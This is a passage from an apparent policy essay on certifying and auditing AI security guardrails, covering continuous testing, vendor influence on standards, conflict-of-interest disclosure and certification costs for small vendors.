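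Standards also take years to write, and attacks change in the meantime. The UK government used this argument against certifying assurance processes now, saying a certificate could imply agreement about best practice that doesn't exist and make firms slower to change their methods. ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automatically and continuously checking whether a changing AI system still meets its requirements, because it considers audits at a single point in time no longer sufficient. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to expire automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

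Continuous checking solves only part of the problem. If a vendor's update lowered a guardrail's block rate from 92% to 85%, a daily automated run of the same attacks would probably reveal the drop within days, long before a yearly audit. Like any fixed test, though, it would miss a new method of attack. Broad duties stay relevant longer than lists of attacks, which is one argument for ETSI's vagueness, but they leave the buyer to work out what a good test looks like this year.

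The suspicion that vendors write the rules has some basis. ETSI's testing principle refers readers to seven outside documents, including one by Nvidia, one by Google, and one by IBM and the World Economic Forum. The rest come from public bodies, governments and OWASP. These citations are only weak evidence of vendor control, because a company's framework can be cited without the company having controlled the standard. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) cites a European Ombudsman case about how the European Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts harmonised standards for AI. The case shows that the concern has reached an official watchdog, though an open case isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

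*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how a vendor can help set priorities for services it sells, and one way to manage that conflict of interest. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, and Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts about what the field should do first. Specifications for top-tier AI red teaming ranked second by cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh by importance. The paper discloses that these recommendations match services Irregular sells, that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews, and that its founders hold shares in the firm. RAND gave the disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted parties.

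This is much better than an unsigned checklist, because readers can see where to be sceptical. But one author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells both red teaming and guardrails, and the conflict statement doesn't cover that. Excluding vendors would be worse, because it would risk more mistakes like the one in NSS Labs' test of Falcon.

Adding buyers would be a better remedy than removing vendors, but buyers have little reason to volunteer. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency consults companies that deploy AI only "as appropriate". In Britain, techUK leads the consortium's industry group and says it will connect companies that build assurance tools with the buyers of AI. One trade body then speaks for both vendors and buyers, who want different things on questions such as whether vendors must publish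 false alarm rates. The five banks that shared a trial could send one person to such a group and split the cost.

Small vendors have good reason to complain about the cost of certification. If a certificate costs $60,000, a vendor with 600 customers pays $100 per customer, while one with ten pays $6,000. The UK roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria in which firms said approval took six months to a year on average, and many had opted out because of the price. Such a certificate shows that a vendor is large enough to pay for it, even if its product is no better than a small vendor's. It would be a better guide to quality if more of the money went to testing and less to paperwork.

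Legislators have tried to limit the burden of audits. Illinois applies its audit rule only above $500 million in revenue. AB 1405 caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, where practicable. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. These measures reduce the cost of being audited, but a small guardrail vendor with an excellent product still has no public test to prove its quality to a bank. A government-funded test with secret attacks and published false alarm rates would help that vendor more than an exemption would.
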